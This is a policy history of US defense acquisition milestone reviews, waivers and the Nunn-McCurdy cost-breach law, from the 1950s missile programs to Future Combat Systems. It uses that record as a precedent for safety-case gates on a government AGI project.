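# Milestone reviews, waivers and cost-breach rules in US defense acquisition as precedents for gating a government AGI project

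## What an acquisition gate is and why it matters for AI

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys its most expensive weapons in phases. An acquisition gate is a formal point between phases that a program may not lawfully pass until an official has reviewed the program and signed an approval. The Pentagon has held such reviews since about 1970. Since 1982, a cost-breach law has added another check when the cost per unit rises too far.

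GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, puts planned spending on the costliest weapon programs at more than $2.4 trillion and the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years. A gate gives officials a chance to catch a bad program while it is still fairly cheap to end. They have often missed that chance. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the costliest programs have wasted billions since 1990, often without delivering anything usable, and gates were in force the whole time. Writers on AI governance now propose gates for a government project to build AI as capable as people. The weapons record is long enough to give some idea of how officials would use the power to refuse a program.

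### The life of a major program

The Department of Defense instruction *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) sets out the current procedure. A program enters the system when officials agree that a military need calls for new equipment and order a comparison of possible solutions. The chosen solution then goes through three phases that take it from risky technology to working weapon, with a milestone (A, B or C) before each phase.

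Milestone A opens the technology maturation and risk reduction phase, in which contractors, usually several in competition, build and test the unproven parts of the design. At the review, the program manager presents a strategy for buying the weapon, the main risks and a plan for dealing with them. The military service that wants the weapon must show that it can afford the lifetime cost. Independent analysts supply a cost estimate and an assessment of the technical risk. The official who approves entry into the phase also sets exit criteria, which are the results the program must produce before it can leave.

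Milestone B formally begins the program and opens engineering and manufacturing development, in which contractors complete the full design, build it and test it. The official approves the program's baseline, the recorded plan for cost, schedule and performance against which auditors later measure growth. (The original baseline is the first one, and the current baseline is the latest revision. Rebaselining, or replacing a baseline with a higher one, reduces the measured growth but not the actual cost.) Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, the official must confirm having considered fifteen factors, including whether the technology has worked in a relevant environment, whether the cost and schedule estimates are reasonable, and whether funding is likely to be available. Until December 2024, the law instead required a certification, a signed statement that specified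 conditions were met. The official now signs a written record of the decision and sends it to the defense committees of Congress within 15 days. If the program later changes in a way that undercuts the decision, the program manager must report the change immediately, and the official may rescind the approval.

By Milestone C, a program usually has prototypes. The review covers test results, design stability, software maturity and any serious manufacturing risks. Approval opens the production and deployment phase, but at first only for low-rate initial production, a limited run that supplies test articles and starts up the factory. Military units then try the weapon in realistic conditions, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the program, reports on whether it is effective, suitable and survivable. The official cannot decide on full-rate production until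 that report is in. Even a program that follows every rule therefore finishes some weapons before realistic testing is over. This overlap between development and production is called concurrency, and the amount varies a good deal between programs.

The milestone decision authority decides at each of these points and is, under the instruction, "the sole and final decision authority." Boards and staff teams advise this official and do preparatory work, but they cannot approve or block a program. For a major program that reached Milestone A after October 1, 2016, the decision belongs by default to the acquisition chief of the military service buying the weapon. In certain cases, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment can take it over or assign it elsewhere. Either way, the official who can reject a program works for the department that wants the weapon, and by default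 for the service that asked for it.

These rules apply in full only to major defense acquisition programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, a program is major if the Secretary of Defense designates it as one, or expects it to cost more than $1 billion in research, development and testing or more than $4.5 billion in procurement, both in fiscal 2024 dollars. Congress set those thresholds in December 2025. The previous thresholds were $525 million and $3.065 billion in fiscal 2020 dollars, so the increase exceeded inflation, and lawyers at Holland & Knight (2025) noted that fewer programs would now face the stricter requirements. GAO's 2026 assessment covered 75 major programs.

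A major program is also subject to the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the cost-breach law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), the Pentagon must report a "significant" breach to Congress. If the breach is "critical" (unit cost 25 percent above the current baseline or 50 percent above the original), the Pentagon must terminate the program or certify that national security requires the program. A breach review can come at any time, even years after an official has approved Milestone C.

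### Five ways past a gate

A program can enter its next phase without meeting all of a gate's requirements, often lawfully. Officials and contractors can bring this about in five main ways: waiver, tailoring, exemption, delegation to a lower official, and starting the next phase's work before approval. The examples below are invented.

A waiver is a recorded decision that a requirement will not apply to one program. Suppose an Army rocket program comes up for Milestone B before its engineers have held a preliminary design review, the meeting at which they show that the basic design is sound. The milestone decision authority signs a waiver, the rocket enters development, and the engineers hold the review eight months later. The 2020 instruction allows this as long as the review takes place as early as possible in the new phase. An official can waive a statutory requirement only if the statute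 permits it.

Tailoring adjusts the reviews, phases or documents to fit the program without changing the law. The program manager proposes which of the Pentagon's own paperwork requirements should apply, and the decision authority accepts or changes the list. Suppose a Navy survey ship is so expensive that the first hull will go straight into service. Its manager could get approval for one combined review in place of Milestones B and C. The instruction lists ships and spacecraft as suitable candidates because building one purely for testing would cost too much. This is reasonable, but combining the reviews removes the chance for an official to examine a finished prototype and decline to build more, unless the official adds a later decision point.

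An exemption places a whole class of programs outside the gate. The U.S. Code's definition of a major program excludes efforts on the rapid prototyping and rapid fielding pathways, certain business systems and software programs, and highly sensitive classified programs. If an Air Force office planned to spend $3 billion developing a drone and set it up as a rapid prototyping effort, the drone would cost three times the research threshold. It still would not legally be a major program, so it would not need Milestone B approval.

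Delegation leaves every requirement in place but changes who judges whether the program has met it. For instance, an under secretary who has twice sent a radar-jamming pod back for more testing hands the decision to the executive who oversees the pod's program office, and that executive approves it within a month. The 2020 instruction calls for decisions at the lowest authorized level so that the people who know the program best can make them quickly. However, those people usually also have the most to lose if the program ends. In July 2026 the Air Force delegated milestone decisions, with listed exceptions, to executives who each run a portfolio of programs, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

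Work can also begin before the gate, which makes it harder for the deciding official to refuse. For example, a missile maker that expects Milestone C in the spring might order tooling and hire 600 people the autumn before, with the program office's encouragement. In the spring, the test results turn out to be poor. The official still has full authority to refuse, but refusing would now mean an idle plant, layoffs and a bill for canceled orders, so the official approves production and asks for the defects to be fixed along the way.

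The five routes leave different records. A waiver has a signature on it, and a tailored program has a memorandum recording what the official agreed to. Delegation and early work both end in an approval that looks like any other in the files. An exempt program never comes to the gate, so it is missing from any tally of gate decisions. Anyone who judged the gates by counting waivers would therefore overrate them, perhaps by a lot.

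### What a gate can do to a program

An official at a gate can stop a program by terminating it, delay it by withholding approval until a test is finished or a cost estimate is redone, or restructure it, for example by cutting the number of units or dropping a troublesome component. A gate can also deter, because a manager who knows that independent analysts will review the figures may fix a weak design beforehand or never propose the program.

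In the history that follows, only termination counts as a stop. Delays, restructurings and withdrawn approvals are counted separately, because delayed programs still go ahead eventually, as restructured ones generally do, and anyone who wants a gate that can hold back something dangerous needs to know whether officials ever refuse for good. This standard leaves out programs that were fixed in time or never proposed, which a defender of the gates could fairly call their best work. But deterrence is very hard to measure, which makes it easy to claim. The Pentagon and Congress also end programs in budget negotiations, with no gate involved, so it has to be clear in each case whether a review led to the termination.

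### From weapons to AI

An AI scaling gate would apply the same device to the growth of AI systems. A project could not train a larger model, or give a model more access (to outside networks, for example), until someone with authority approved. Its developers would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They would bear the burden of proof, and could not pass just because nobody had shown the system to be dangerous. A state AGI project is a government-run or government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends checkpoints that a US project of this kind could pass only with a safety case.

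If the military ran the project, acquisition rules would be the nearest working model for such a gate. Pentagon officials already decide, under written rules and with rivals abroad in mind, whether multibillion-dollar programs with unfinished technology may continue. The Pentagon also judges its own programs, as a government would have to do with its own AGI project, whereas a drug regulator or nuclear licensing body usually judges a private applicant. But milestone reviews mostly ask whether a weapon will work, on time and at a tolerable price, and a wrong approval tends to waste money and years. Hastings-Woodhouse is worried about a loss of control that nobody could reverse, and about dangers that could arise while a model is still in training. The weapons record is therefore much better evidence of whether officials will use a power to refuse than of whether they could recognize an unsafe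 AI system. The existing gates also might not apply to an AGI project, which would be largely software and probably highly classified, because the law already excludes many software programs and many highly classified programs from the definition of a major program.

The remaining questions are how often gates stopped programs and how programs got past them. The answers need to be read together, because a low count of stops could mean either that the gates kept bad programs from ever coming forward or that officials let bad programs through. The routes that programs took past the gates are the best evidence of which happened.

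## From concurrent missile programs to the first formal reviews, 1954-1991

When the Air Force began a crash effort to build long-range ballistic missiles in 1954, the Pentagon had no department-wide gates for weapon programs. According to *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (Fox 2011), each military service generally ran its own programs, with very little interference from the Secretary of Defense. The department added gates later, mostly in reaction to programs that had gone badly, but the missile program supplied the best argument for doing without them.

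### The case for building before testing was finished

Brig. Gen. Bernard Schriever ran the missile program and called his method concurrency. In *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*, Schriever (1958) wrote that the aim from the outset was "to compress time, to beat the clock." He traced the effort to a breakthrough in thermonuclear weapons in 1952 and 1953 that made it possible to fit a powerful warhead in a missile's nose. In 1954 a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann urged the Air Force to speed up its missile work and create a new organization to manage it.

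Usually, engineers finished a design, testers proved it, the factory tooled up, and then the service built bases and trained crews, so a delay at any step held up everything after it. According to a U.S. Space Force history, Schriever's division instead developed, produced and tested missiles at the same time, under a single plan. The Air Force would have a production line ready if the flight tests succeeded, but would have to rebuild or scrap hardware it had already paid for if they failed. That is a reasonable risk when a late weapon would be much worse than wasted money, and Schriever thought the country was in a race.

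He also paid for backups. By the middle of 1955 the program had hired alternate contractors for the airframe, engines, guidance and nose cone, and the Air Force was developing a second missile, the Titan, in case the first, the Atlas, failed or came late. The effort cost more than $1 billion a year, and Schriever judged it considerably larger than the Manhattan Project. The President and the National Security Council had given the missiles the highest national priority. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Missile Program* explains that this priority secured the funding before anyone had shown that the weapon would work. In a milestone review, a program has to provide that evidence.

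The tests went badly at first. Six months before the Atlas was due to enter service, the fifth in a row exploded at Cape Canaveral, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Secretary of Defense called in Schriever and the contractors to discuss what to do. They fixed the problem, and the first Atlas went on alert in 1959, although the Air Force had retired the whole Atlas force by 1965 in favor of better missiles. Concurrency worked by its makers' own standard, but it removed some useful checks along with the red tape, which led to failed flights and cost overruns. Few later programs had Schriever's backup contractors or his budget, but any program with a rival abroad could use his argument about time, and a state AGI project very likely would.

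### Fixed prices and the C-5A

Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, took over a department with chronic overruns. Fox cites a Harvard study of twelve weapon programs of the 1950s that took, on average, 36 percent longer than planned. McNamara responded by moving decisions into his own office, and this created the first milestone.

McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, dates the first formal review to a directive of February 1964, which required a service to get Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's approval before starting full development of a major weapon. The service submitted its plans, McNamara's staff examined them and raised objections, and McNamara then approved the program, with or without changes, or delayed it. A revision in July 1965 added a second milestone. The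 Pentagon's comptroller enforced these decisions by withholding money for any phase McNamara had not approved. McNicol does not list cancellation among the possible decisions, though McNamara had the authority to cancel a program.

McNamara designed the milestones around a new kind of contract, total package procurement. A company that won the development work on a weapon usually faced little or no competition for the production work, so it could charge more. Under the new contract, companies had to bid a fixed price for both at once, which meant pricing the production of a weapon that nobody had yet designed in detail. Total package procurement combined the commitments to develop and produce a weapon, rather than overlapping the work itself as Schriever had.

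The C-5A, an Air Force transport plane built by Lockheed, became the best-known failure. In November 1968 A. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst, told a congressional committee that the plane could run about $2 billion over its original estimate. Two months later the Air Force ordered a second batch, before flight tests were finished. It ended up with 81 planes instead of the planned 115, and later had to replace their wings. The F-111 and F-14A fighters, which Fox also lists as total package programs, had large overruns too.

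Fox gives two reasons for the failure. The services kept changing what they wanted, which made it unclear who was responsible for the extra cost. They also chose not to enforce most of the contracts, because switching to another company would have caused delays. The government had a strong threat against its contractors on paper, but carrying it out would have hurt the service that wanted the weapon. Fox writes that McNamara gave up on the contracts in 1966, though McNicol finds some evidence that the Pentagon used them until the end of the decade.

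### Packard's council and "fly before you buy"

David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, became Deputy Secretary of Defense in January 1969. That May he issued a six-page memorandum creating the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council. Information Spectrum's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council* (1983), a contractor's study for the Pentagon's acquisition college, describes how it worked. The council's four original members were the officials in charge of research and engineering, installations and logistics, the budget, and systems analysis. They met before a major program defined its contract, before it began full-scale development and before it began production. These points became Milestones I, II and III, the predecessors of today's A, B and C. The council advised the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who made the decision. In July 1971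 the Pentagon wrote the system into Directive 5000.1, the first of the 5000-series documents that have set out its acquisition rules since.

McNicol points out that Packard kept most of McNamara's review process and changed the policies around it, though historians often present Packard's reforms as a return of power to the services. Packard ruled out total package procurement and discouraged fixed-price contracts for development. The decision to produce a weapon now usually came several years after the decision to develop it. Before full development, Packard added a phase in which contractors had to show that the critical technology worked, a policy known as "fly before you buy." He also strengthened testing and called for independent cost estimates. Between milestones, a service could run its program freely as long as cost, schedule and performance stayed within the approved limits.

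The reforms seem to have helped. McNicol compared the unit cost that each program promised at the start of full development with its final unit cost, adjusting for changes in the number of units. Average growth was about 74 percent for programs that began full development in the second half of the 1960s and about 37 percent for those that began later. The average fell because far fewer programs had disastrous cost growth, not because most programs got cheaper. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether Packard's changes made any difference, and one group argued that the improvement disappeared once they accounted for how long programs lasted. McNicol accounted for both program length and how tight defense budgets were, and still found a large effect.

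This is some of the best evidence that gates can improve programs without stopping them, but it does not isolate the council's contribution. McNicol attributes a substantial part of the gain to the change in contracts. He also thinks the longer period of technical work before full development was probably the most important reason programs started with more realistic plans.

### How often the council refused

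No official count of the council's refusals appears to exist, and the closest substitute is a count of its reviews. *A Critique of the Performance of the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council* (Staats, 1978), written when Elmer Staats headed the GAO, lists 178 reviews of 92 programs from 1969 through 1976. Of these, 123 were regular milestone reviews and 16 were supplemental, generally for purposes such as approving production spending before the regular milestone. The other 39 were special reviews, which the council held when a program broke its approved limits or ran into other serious trouble. Special reviews rose from 2 in 1973 to 14 in 1975.

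Staats suspected that some of the special reviews had started out as milestone reviews. When a program turned out not to be ready, it got a special review instead, and its milestone moved to a later date. If so, the council was delaying programs fairly often. But Staats also acknowledged that the services might have been late with their paperwork, and nobody recorded which explanation was correct.

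The records were generally poor. The council kept no minutes, and Staats recommended that it start. Officials described leaving a meeting thinking they had an agreement, then learning that someone had reconsidered. One project went more than five years without a signed decision paper, partly because a staff member mislaid the copy for several months. The Pentagon would not let GAO's auditors attend the meetings. Even the number of reviews is uncertain. Information Spectrum counted 319 reviews of about 160 programs through 1982, and its yearly figures add up to 230 by the end of 1976, well above GAO's 178.

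Information Spectrum judged the council effective because programs were reviewed and authorized before changing phase, managers got the decisions they needed, and the process imposed discipline. A council that approved every program would also meet that standard, so we can infer little about refusals from this judgment. Information Spectrum also chose the study's sixteen cases from programs that had come before the council at least twice, which would exclude any program the council canceled at its first review.

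*Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015) counted cancellations, meaning major programs that ended after passing Milestone II without producing weapons for regular use.

| Fiscal years | Defense funding | Cancellations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970-1982 | Stable or rising | 6 | 0.5 |
| 1983-1985 | Stable or rising | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1986-1989 | Falling sharply | 9 | 2.3 |
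| 1990-1993 | Falling sharply | 13 | 3.3 |

Even if the council caused all six cancellations in the first row, that would be only about one for every 53 of its reviews. The true number of stops could be higher, because the count leaves out programs that ended before Milestone II, or lower, because a program can end for reasons unrelated to a review. McNicol and colleagues found that, among all 53 programs cancelled through 2012, the median program ended 4.3 years after Milestone II. The Secretary's office initiated 43 percent of the cancellations and the services 34 percent, although the researchers assigned doubtful cases to the Secretary's office. Cancellations clustered in periods when the defense budget fell. Changes in the review system had no statistically significant association with the yearly cancellation rate.

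Money mattered so much partly because the council's approval did not release any. Funds came through a separate budget process, where officials who had lost an argument in the council could reopen it, several people told Information Spectrum. The council also approved programs for full development and production when officials knew the available money was inadequate, according to a 1979 Pentagon management study that Information Spectrum quotes.

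The services complained of interference, and one project official claimed to have given about 70 briefings for a single review. In 1977 the Secretary handed most Milestone I reviews to the services but kept the final decision. Staats objected that each service had its own interests and was unlikely to judge its programs objectively. In 1981 and 1982 the Pentagon cut the Secretary-level reviews of each program to two and normally left the production decision to the service if the program had stayed within its limits. By Information Spectrum's count, the council held 41 reviews in 1974 and 11 in 1982.

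### The first cost-breach law

Congress, by contrast, complained that it heard about overruns too late. In May 1981 Senator Sam Nunn proposed requiring the Pentagon to report any large rise in a weapon's unit cost. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* records that Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, compared this to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks." The Senate passed the amendment anyway, 94 to 0, but it covered only one fiscal year. Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy then wrote a permanent version, which President Reagan signed in September 1982.

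The law measured unit cost in two ways. One was the total cost of development, procurement and construction divided by the number of units. The other was roughly one year's procurement funding divided by the number of units it bought. If either figure rose more than 15 percent above the baseline, the service secretary had to notify Congress, explain the increase, and name the people responsible for managing the program and controlling its cost. If the increase exceeded 25 percent, the secretary also had to certify that the program was essential to national security, that no viable cost-effective alternative existed, that the new estimate was reasonable, and that the program's managers could control further cost growth.

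If the report or certification came late, the program could not commit any more money unless the Armed Services Committees agreed. That was the only penalty, so a service that filed on time could continue a program at almost any price. McCurdy was counting on embarrassment to make senior officials ask whether the weapon was still worth buying when they faced a bad reaction from Congress, the White House budget office or the public.

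The baseline was the law's weak point. The 1982 text defined it as the program's first report to Congress or the comprehensive annual report for the previous fiscal year, whichever was later. An established program therefore got a new baseline every year. A missile with a unit cost of $1 million that rose by 14 percent a year would never cross the 15 percent reporting threshold, because each increase would be measured from the previous year's higher figure. After five years the missile would cost about $1.93 million, and the service would not have had to report a breach. Congress replaced the annual report with a formal program baseline in 1994, but the Pentagon could revise that too. Congress did not add a comparison with the original baseline until 2006.

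Congress also softened the penalty in the law for fiscal 1990 and 1991. A late report now froze spending only on major contracts, and the freeze ended 30 days after the report arrived. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts and officials who could recall no program that ended because of a breach before December 2001. The cost-breach law therefore gave Congress information through 1991 but probably did not end any programs.

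### A separate test office and the Sergeant York gun

Until 1983, the services ran the realistic tests of their own weapons and reported the results up their own chains of command. That September, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation over the Pentagon's objections. The President appoints the director, who reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and also sends findings to Congress. The law also barred full-rate production until the director had submitted a report, though the report did not have to be favorable. The administration did not fill the job until 1985, when it chose John Krings, a former McDonnell Douglas test pilot. The office still exists, although the Pentagon cut its staff heavily in 2025.

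One of the first weapons to come before Krings was the Sergeant York, an Army gun meant to protect tanks from Soviet aircraft and helicopters. It combined two 40-millimeter cannon, an old tank chassis and a radar adapted from a fighter jet. Since the main parts already existed, the Army thought it could save years by moving quickly. It chose Ford Aerospace to build the gun in 1981 and ordered the first production models in 1982, before Ford had fixed the faults exposed by early testing and before the most important evidence came in.

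That evidence came from tests in the spring of 1985, in which Army crews used the guns in mock battles against planes and helicopters and fired live rounds at target drones. Krings's office sent Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger its own assessment, which concluded that the Sergeant York improved on the Army's older gun but broke down too often and did not protect troops adequately. Soviet helicopters could also now carry missiles that outranged it. On August 27, 1985, Weinberger canceled the program, saying that the gun's marginal improvements were not worth the additional cost. The government had spent about $1.8 billion, and the Army had planned to buy 618 guns.

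Weinberger chose to stop buying the Sergeant York. The law would have let him buy more guns once the director had reported, however bad the report was. But the director's new office had given him an assessment from outside the Army, which had spent years defending the gun. Congress was entitled to see the assessment too, so it would have been awkward for Weinberger to go on buying. The evidence arrived three years after the first production order, so even this success for independent testing came after the government had spent most of the money it could have saved by waiting.

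### The 1986 reforms and the A-12

In July 1985, amid scandals over overpriced spare parts, Reagan asked Packard to lead a commission on how the Pentagon was run. It reported in 1986 that too many officials were involved in each program and that none was clearly responsible. The commission wanted one senior official in charge of buying weapons, and Congress created an under secretary for acquisition that year. Program managers would report to a program executive officer, who would report to the service's acquisition chief, who would report to the under secretary. The commission also called for more prototypes and earlier operational testing. A new Defense Acquisition Board replaced Packard's old council. McNicol and colleagues date the board's start to late fiscal 1987 or early fiscal 1988 and note that the Pentagon did not carry out all the reforms until 1990.

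A short chain of command makes it clearer who is responsible, but bad news then has to pass through a few people who each have a stake in the program. The A-12, a stealth attack plane for the Navy's aircraft carriers, showed how badly this could go.

In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a type of contract Packard had discouraged in 1969. The companies had to absorb any cost above a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The Navy ran the A-12 as a special-access program, so secrecy rules limited how many people could examine it. By early 1990 the contractors' own cost reports showed the work running late and well over budget. Cost analysts in the Navy and on the Secretary's staff noticed, and one projected an overrun of about $1 billion.

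Those warnings did not reach Defense Secretary Dick Cheney in time. In April 1990, after a review of the Pentagon's major aircraft programs, Cheney told Congress that the A-12 should continue, with the purchase cut to 620 planes. A few weeks later the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the first flight date and exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer who investigated, reported in November that the program manager had known of the pessimistic projections but passed on more hopeful ones, and that pressure to keep the program moving had discouraged people from speaking up. The Navy removed the program manager and censured two admirals.

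In December Cheney ordered the Navy to show why he should not end the program. The Navy could not tell him what the plane would finally cost, and continuing would have meant asking Congress for more money to rescue the contractors. Cheney refused. The Navy, which had paid the companies about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft, terminated the contract for default on January 7, 1991.

Here too a person made the decision, but this time the formal reviews had misled him. The analysts had the right answer months before Cheney testified, so the review failed because of who controlled the information, and more technical expertise would not have fixed that. The contractors' inability to pay finally forced the decision. If they could have absorbed the loss, the program might well have survived longer. The A-12 may not appear in the table of cancellations above, because McNicol and colleagues excluded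 secret special-access programs from their data. The contractors sued over the termination and settled in 2014 by giving the Navy $400 million in aircraft and services.

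## Congress turns approval into certification, 2003-2009

In May 2003 the Army began full development of Future Combat Systems, a plan to replace most of its fighting vehicles with lighter ones that would share information over a new network. Most of the technologies the plan depended on were not ready. The Pentagon canceled the program six years later, after spending about $18 billion. By then Congress had changed the law on both kinds of gate. From 2006, the official who approved full development had to certify that a program met a list of conditions. From 2009, a critical cost breach meant termination unless the Secretary of Defense certified that the program should continue.

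### Future Combat Systems

The Army wanted armored brigades that it could send abroad quickly, so it planned vehicles of about 19 tons that a C-130 transport plane could carry. Vehicles that light have thin armor. The network was supposed to make up for this by letting crews find and hit an enemy before the enemy could fire at them. If it fell short, the crews would be badly exposed, so the whole program depended on technology that nobody had yet built. The Army doubted that its own staff could manage something so complex, so it hired Boeing to help run the program, almost as a partner.

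The Pentagon rates technologies on a scale of readiness from 1 to 9. At level 5, a technology works in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 7, a prototype with the form and function of the finished product has worked in realistic conditions. Pentagon policy preferred level 7 before full development. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) gives the Army's ratings of the program's critical technologies:

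| Readiness level | May 2003 | August 2006 | July 2007 | January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| 5 or lower | 42 | 11 | 12 | 4 |

At the start, none of the 52 technologies met the preferred standard, and 42 had not even reached level 6. The later columns look better partly because the Army dropped some technologies from its assessments, which cut the total to 44. Independent reviewers had not yet confirmed 13 of the 37 level 6 ratings for January 2009. *Defense Acquisitions* (Francis, 2009), testimony given to the Senate that June, puts the share of technologies nearing maturity in 2003 at 40 percent. That is about twice what the table implies, but most of the technologies were immature by either figure.

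The program could pass Milestone B in this state because the maturity standard was only Pentagon policy. According to Francis, the Secretary's office applied its policies strictly only in about the program's last two years. Army officials had expected to bring the remaining technologies to maturity in three years.

*Lessons from the Army Future Combat Systems Program*, a later RAND study, found that the Army had written the requirements hastily and with too little technical analysis. The two most important capabilities, fitting the vehicles into a C-130 and gathering battlefield intelligence in real time, had the weakest technical basis. Staff reportedly neglected the plan for how the systems would work together because they were busy preparing the requirements document for Milestone B, so the gate shifted their effort toward paperwork. The program also had independent review teams, but program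 officials thought the reviewers too often lacked expertise or influence, or had ties to the program.

The problems grew after approval. The vehicles went from 19 tons to 29, so the Army had to give up on the C-130 as their main transport. The software estimate more than tripled, to over 114 million lines of code. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) reports that the estimated total cost rose from $89.8 billion in 2003 to $159.3 billion in 2009, in fiscal 2009 dollars. By 2009 the Army had used about 60 percent of its planned development time and money and had only reached preliminary design. It still planned to ask for the first production money in February 2010, before most of the prototypes arrived. By the production decision in 2013, its requests to Congress would have passed $50 billion, which would have made production very hard to refuse.

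Congress saw the danger and in 2006 ordered a "go/no-go" review, to follow the preliminary design review. The Secretary of Defense would have to decide whether to continue, restructure or terminate the program. He would also have to determine whether every critical technology had reached level 6 and whether real demonstrations, rather than simulations, had shown that the concept worked. The Pentagon then wrote its own criteria for the review. GAO noted that these called for early prototypes and tests of selected capabilities but did not require the Army to demonstrate that the concept as a whole worked.

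Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed canceling the vehicles in April 2009 without waiting for the review, and the Pentagon canceled the whole acquisition program in June. Gates thought the designs, which relied on information in place of heavier armor, did not reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to a report in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* series, he also wanted more confidence in the requirements and the technology before going ahead with vehicles estimated to cost more than $87 billion.

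The cancellation counts as a stop, but the required review was only partly responsible. Gates acted before the review took place, and his objection concerned the kind of war the Army was fighting, which a checklist of technical maturity would not have covered. The approaching review may still have helped. Congress had set a deadline for a decision and told GAO to report on the program every year, so much of the evidence against the program was already public.

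The Pentagon soon relaxed its standards again. In December 2009 it approved low-rate initial production of the first equipment left over from the program, including radios and ground sensors, although it had acknowledged that the equipment was immature, unreliable and not performing as required. It attached restrictions, including further reviews, but GAO warned that the Army might still give soldiers unacceptable equipment.

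### What the official had to sign

In January 2006 Congress barred any major program from receiving Milestone B approval until the official serving as milestone decision authority had certified it. According to the U.S. Code, the list of conditions had ten items when Congress reorganized it in 2008, and Congress revised it several more times. In the 2016 version, the official had to certify that the program's technology had worked in a relevant environment and, after a preliminary design review, that the program had a high likelihood of accomplishing its mission. The official also had to make written determinations on fourteen other points, including whether the program was affordable compared with alternatives, whether it complied with the Pentagon's policies, whether its estimates were reasonable and whether funding was likely. Officials still have to consider the estimates and funding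 today.

Future Combat Systems would have failed the technology condition. "Demonstrated in a relevant environment" is roughly the definition of level 6, and 42 of the program's 52 critical technologies were below that level in 2003. Under the later law, the official would have had to refuse approval, sign a waiver or make a false statement. But level 6 is lower than the level 7 that Pentagon policy preferred. A program could therefore satisfy the law and still face years of difficult engineering, like the Army's effort to fit its new technologies into working vehicles.

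The 2006 law also made one person responsible for the certification. The milestone decision authority could not delegate it and had to keep records of the basis for it, a clear improvement on the poor records that Packard's council had left. In 2008, Congress added the duty to report later changes and the power to withdraw an approval.

The official could waive one or more of the conditions after finding that the Pentagon would otherwise "be unable to meet critical national security objectives." The law did not define those objectives. The official had to send the waiver and its reasons to the defense committees within 30 days, but did not need their consent. The official could not delegate this power either, so the person who wanted to approve a program that fell short also decided whether national security justified it.

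The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 made waivers more burdensome. The official now had to review a program with a waiver at least once a year until it met the waived conditions. Until then, the Pentagon's budget documents had to state prominently that the program had not fully satisfied the certification requirements. In 2011 Congress let the official end the yearly reviews for some programs that had needed a new certification after a cost breach. The program had to be too far along to meet the waived condition, and the official had to have dealt with the underlying problem in another way.

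These rules probably discouraged casual waivers, but they also gave officials a reason to certify borderline programs instead. Certification avoided the notice to Congress, yearly reviews and budget warning that followed a waiver. Words such as "reasonable" and "affordable" left room for generous judgments, and so did the technology ratings. In 2008, independent reviewers suggested that the Army provide more justification for the level 6 ratings of three Future Combat Systems technologies. The number of waivers therefore reflects how often officials admitted that a program fell short, but leaves out programs that fell short and were certified anyway.

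The 2009 act tried to limit this discretion too. It required the official to base the technology finding on an independent review by the Pentagon's research and engineering director. The cost and schedule estimates needed the agreement of the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who heads an analysis office outside the military services. These reviewers from outside the program gave the certification more substance, though they all still worked for the Pentagon. Congress removed the certification in December 2024.

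### Measuring from the original baseline

The estimated total cost of Future Combat Systems rose 77 percent after inflation, yet the program is not among the 47 that GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) lists as having breached between 1997 and 2009. GAO does not say why, and the cost-breach law measures unit cost, not total cost. But until Congress added a comparison with the original baseline in 2006, a program could grow that much without a critical breach if the Pentagon kept replacing its baseline.

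The law still measures unit cost in two ways, and growth in either can cause a breach. Program acquisition unit cost includes development and construction, which procurement unit cost excludes. In 1994 Congress changed procurement unit cost to cover the whole program instead of a single year's purchases, and took inflation out of the calculation. Growth is the new unit cost minus the baseline, divided by the baseline.

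Under the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars*, a breach is significant if unit cost is at least 15 percent above the current baseline or 30 percent above the original, compared with 25 and 50 percent for a critical breach. Suppose that an aircraft starts with a baseline of $100 million per plane, and that the Pentagon sets a new current baseline each time the estimate rises:

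| New unit cost | Current baseline | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | $100 million | 20% | 20% |
| $145 million | $120 million | 21% | 45% |
| $155 million | $145 million | 7% | 55% |

The plane never has a critical breach against the current baseline. It has two significant breaches, each requiring only a report to Congress, and the last increase is too small to report. Against the original baseline, it has a critical breach at $155 million. Before 2006, the Pentagon could have raised the price by more than half in this way without certifying anything.

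According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon found that the 2006 change immediately put 11 programs in significant breach that had not been in breach under the old rule. The Pentagon also tightened its policy in 2008, allowing a new current baseline only in certain cases, such as at a milestone or after a fully funded major restructuring, and not as a way to avoid a breach.

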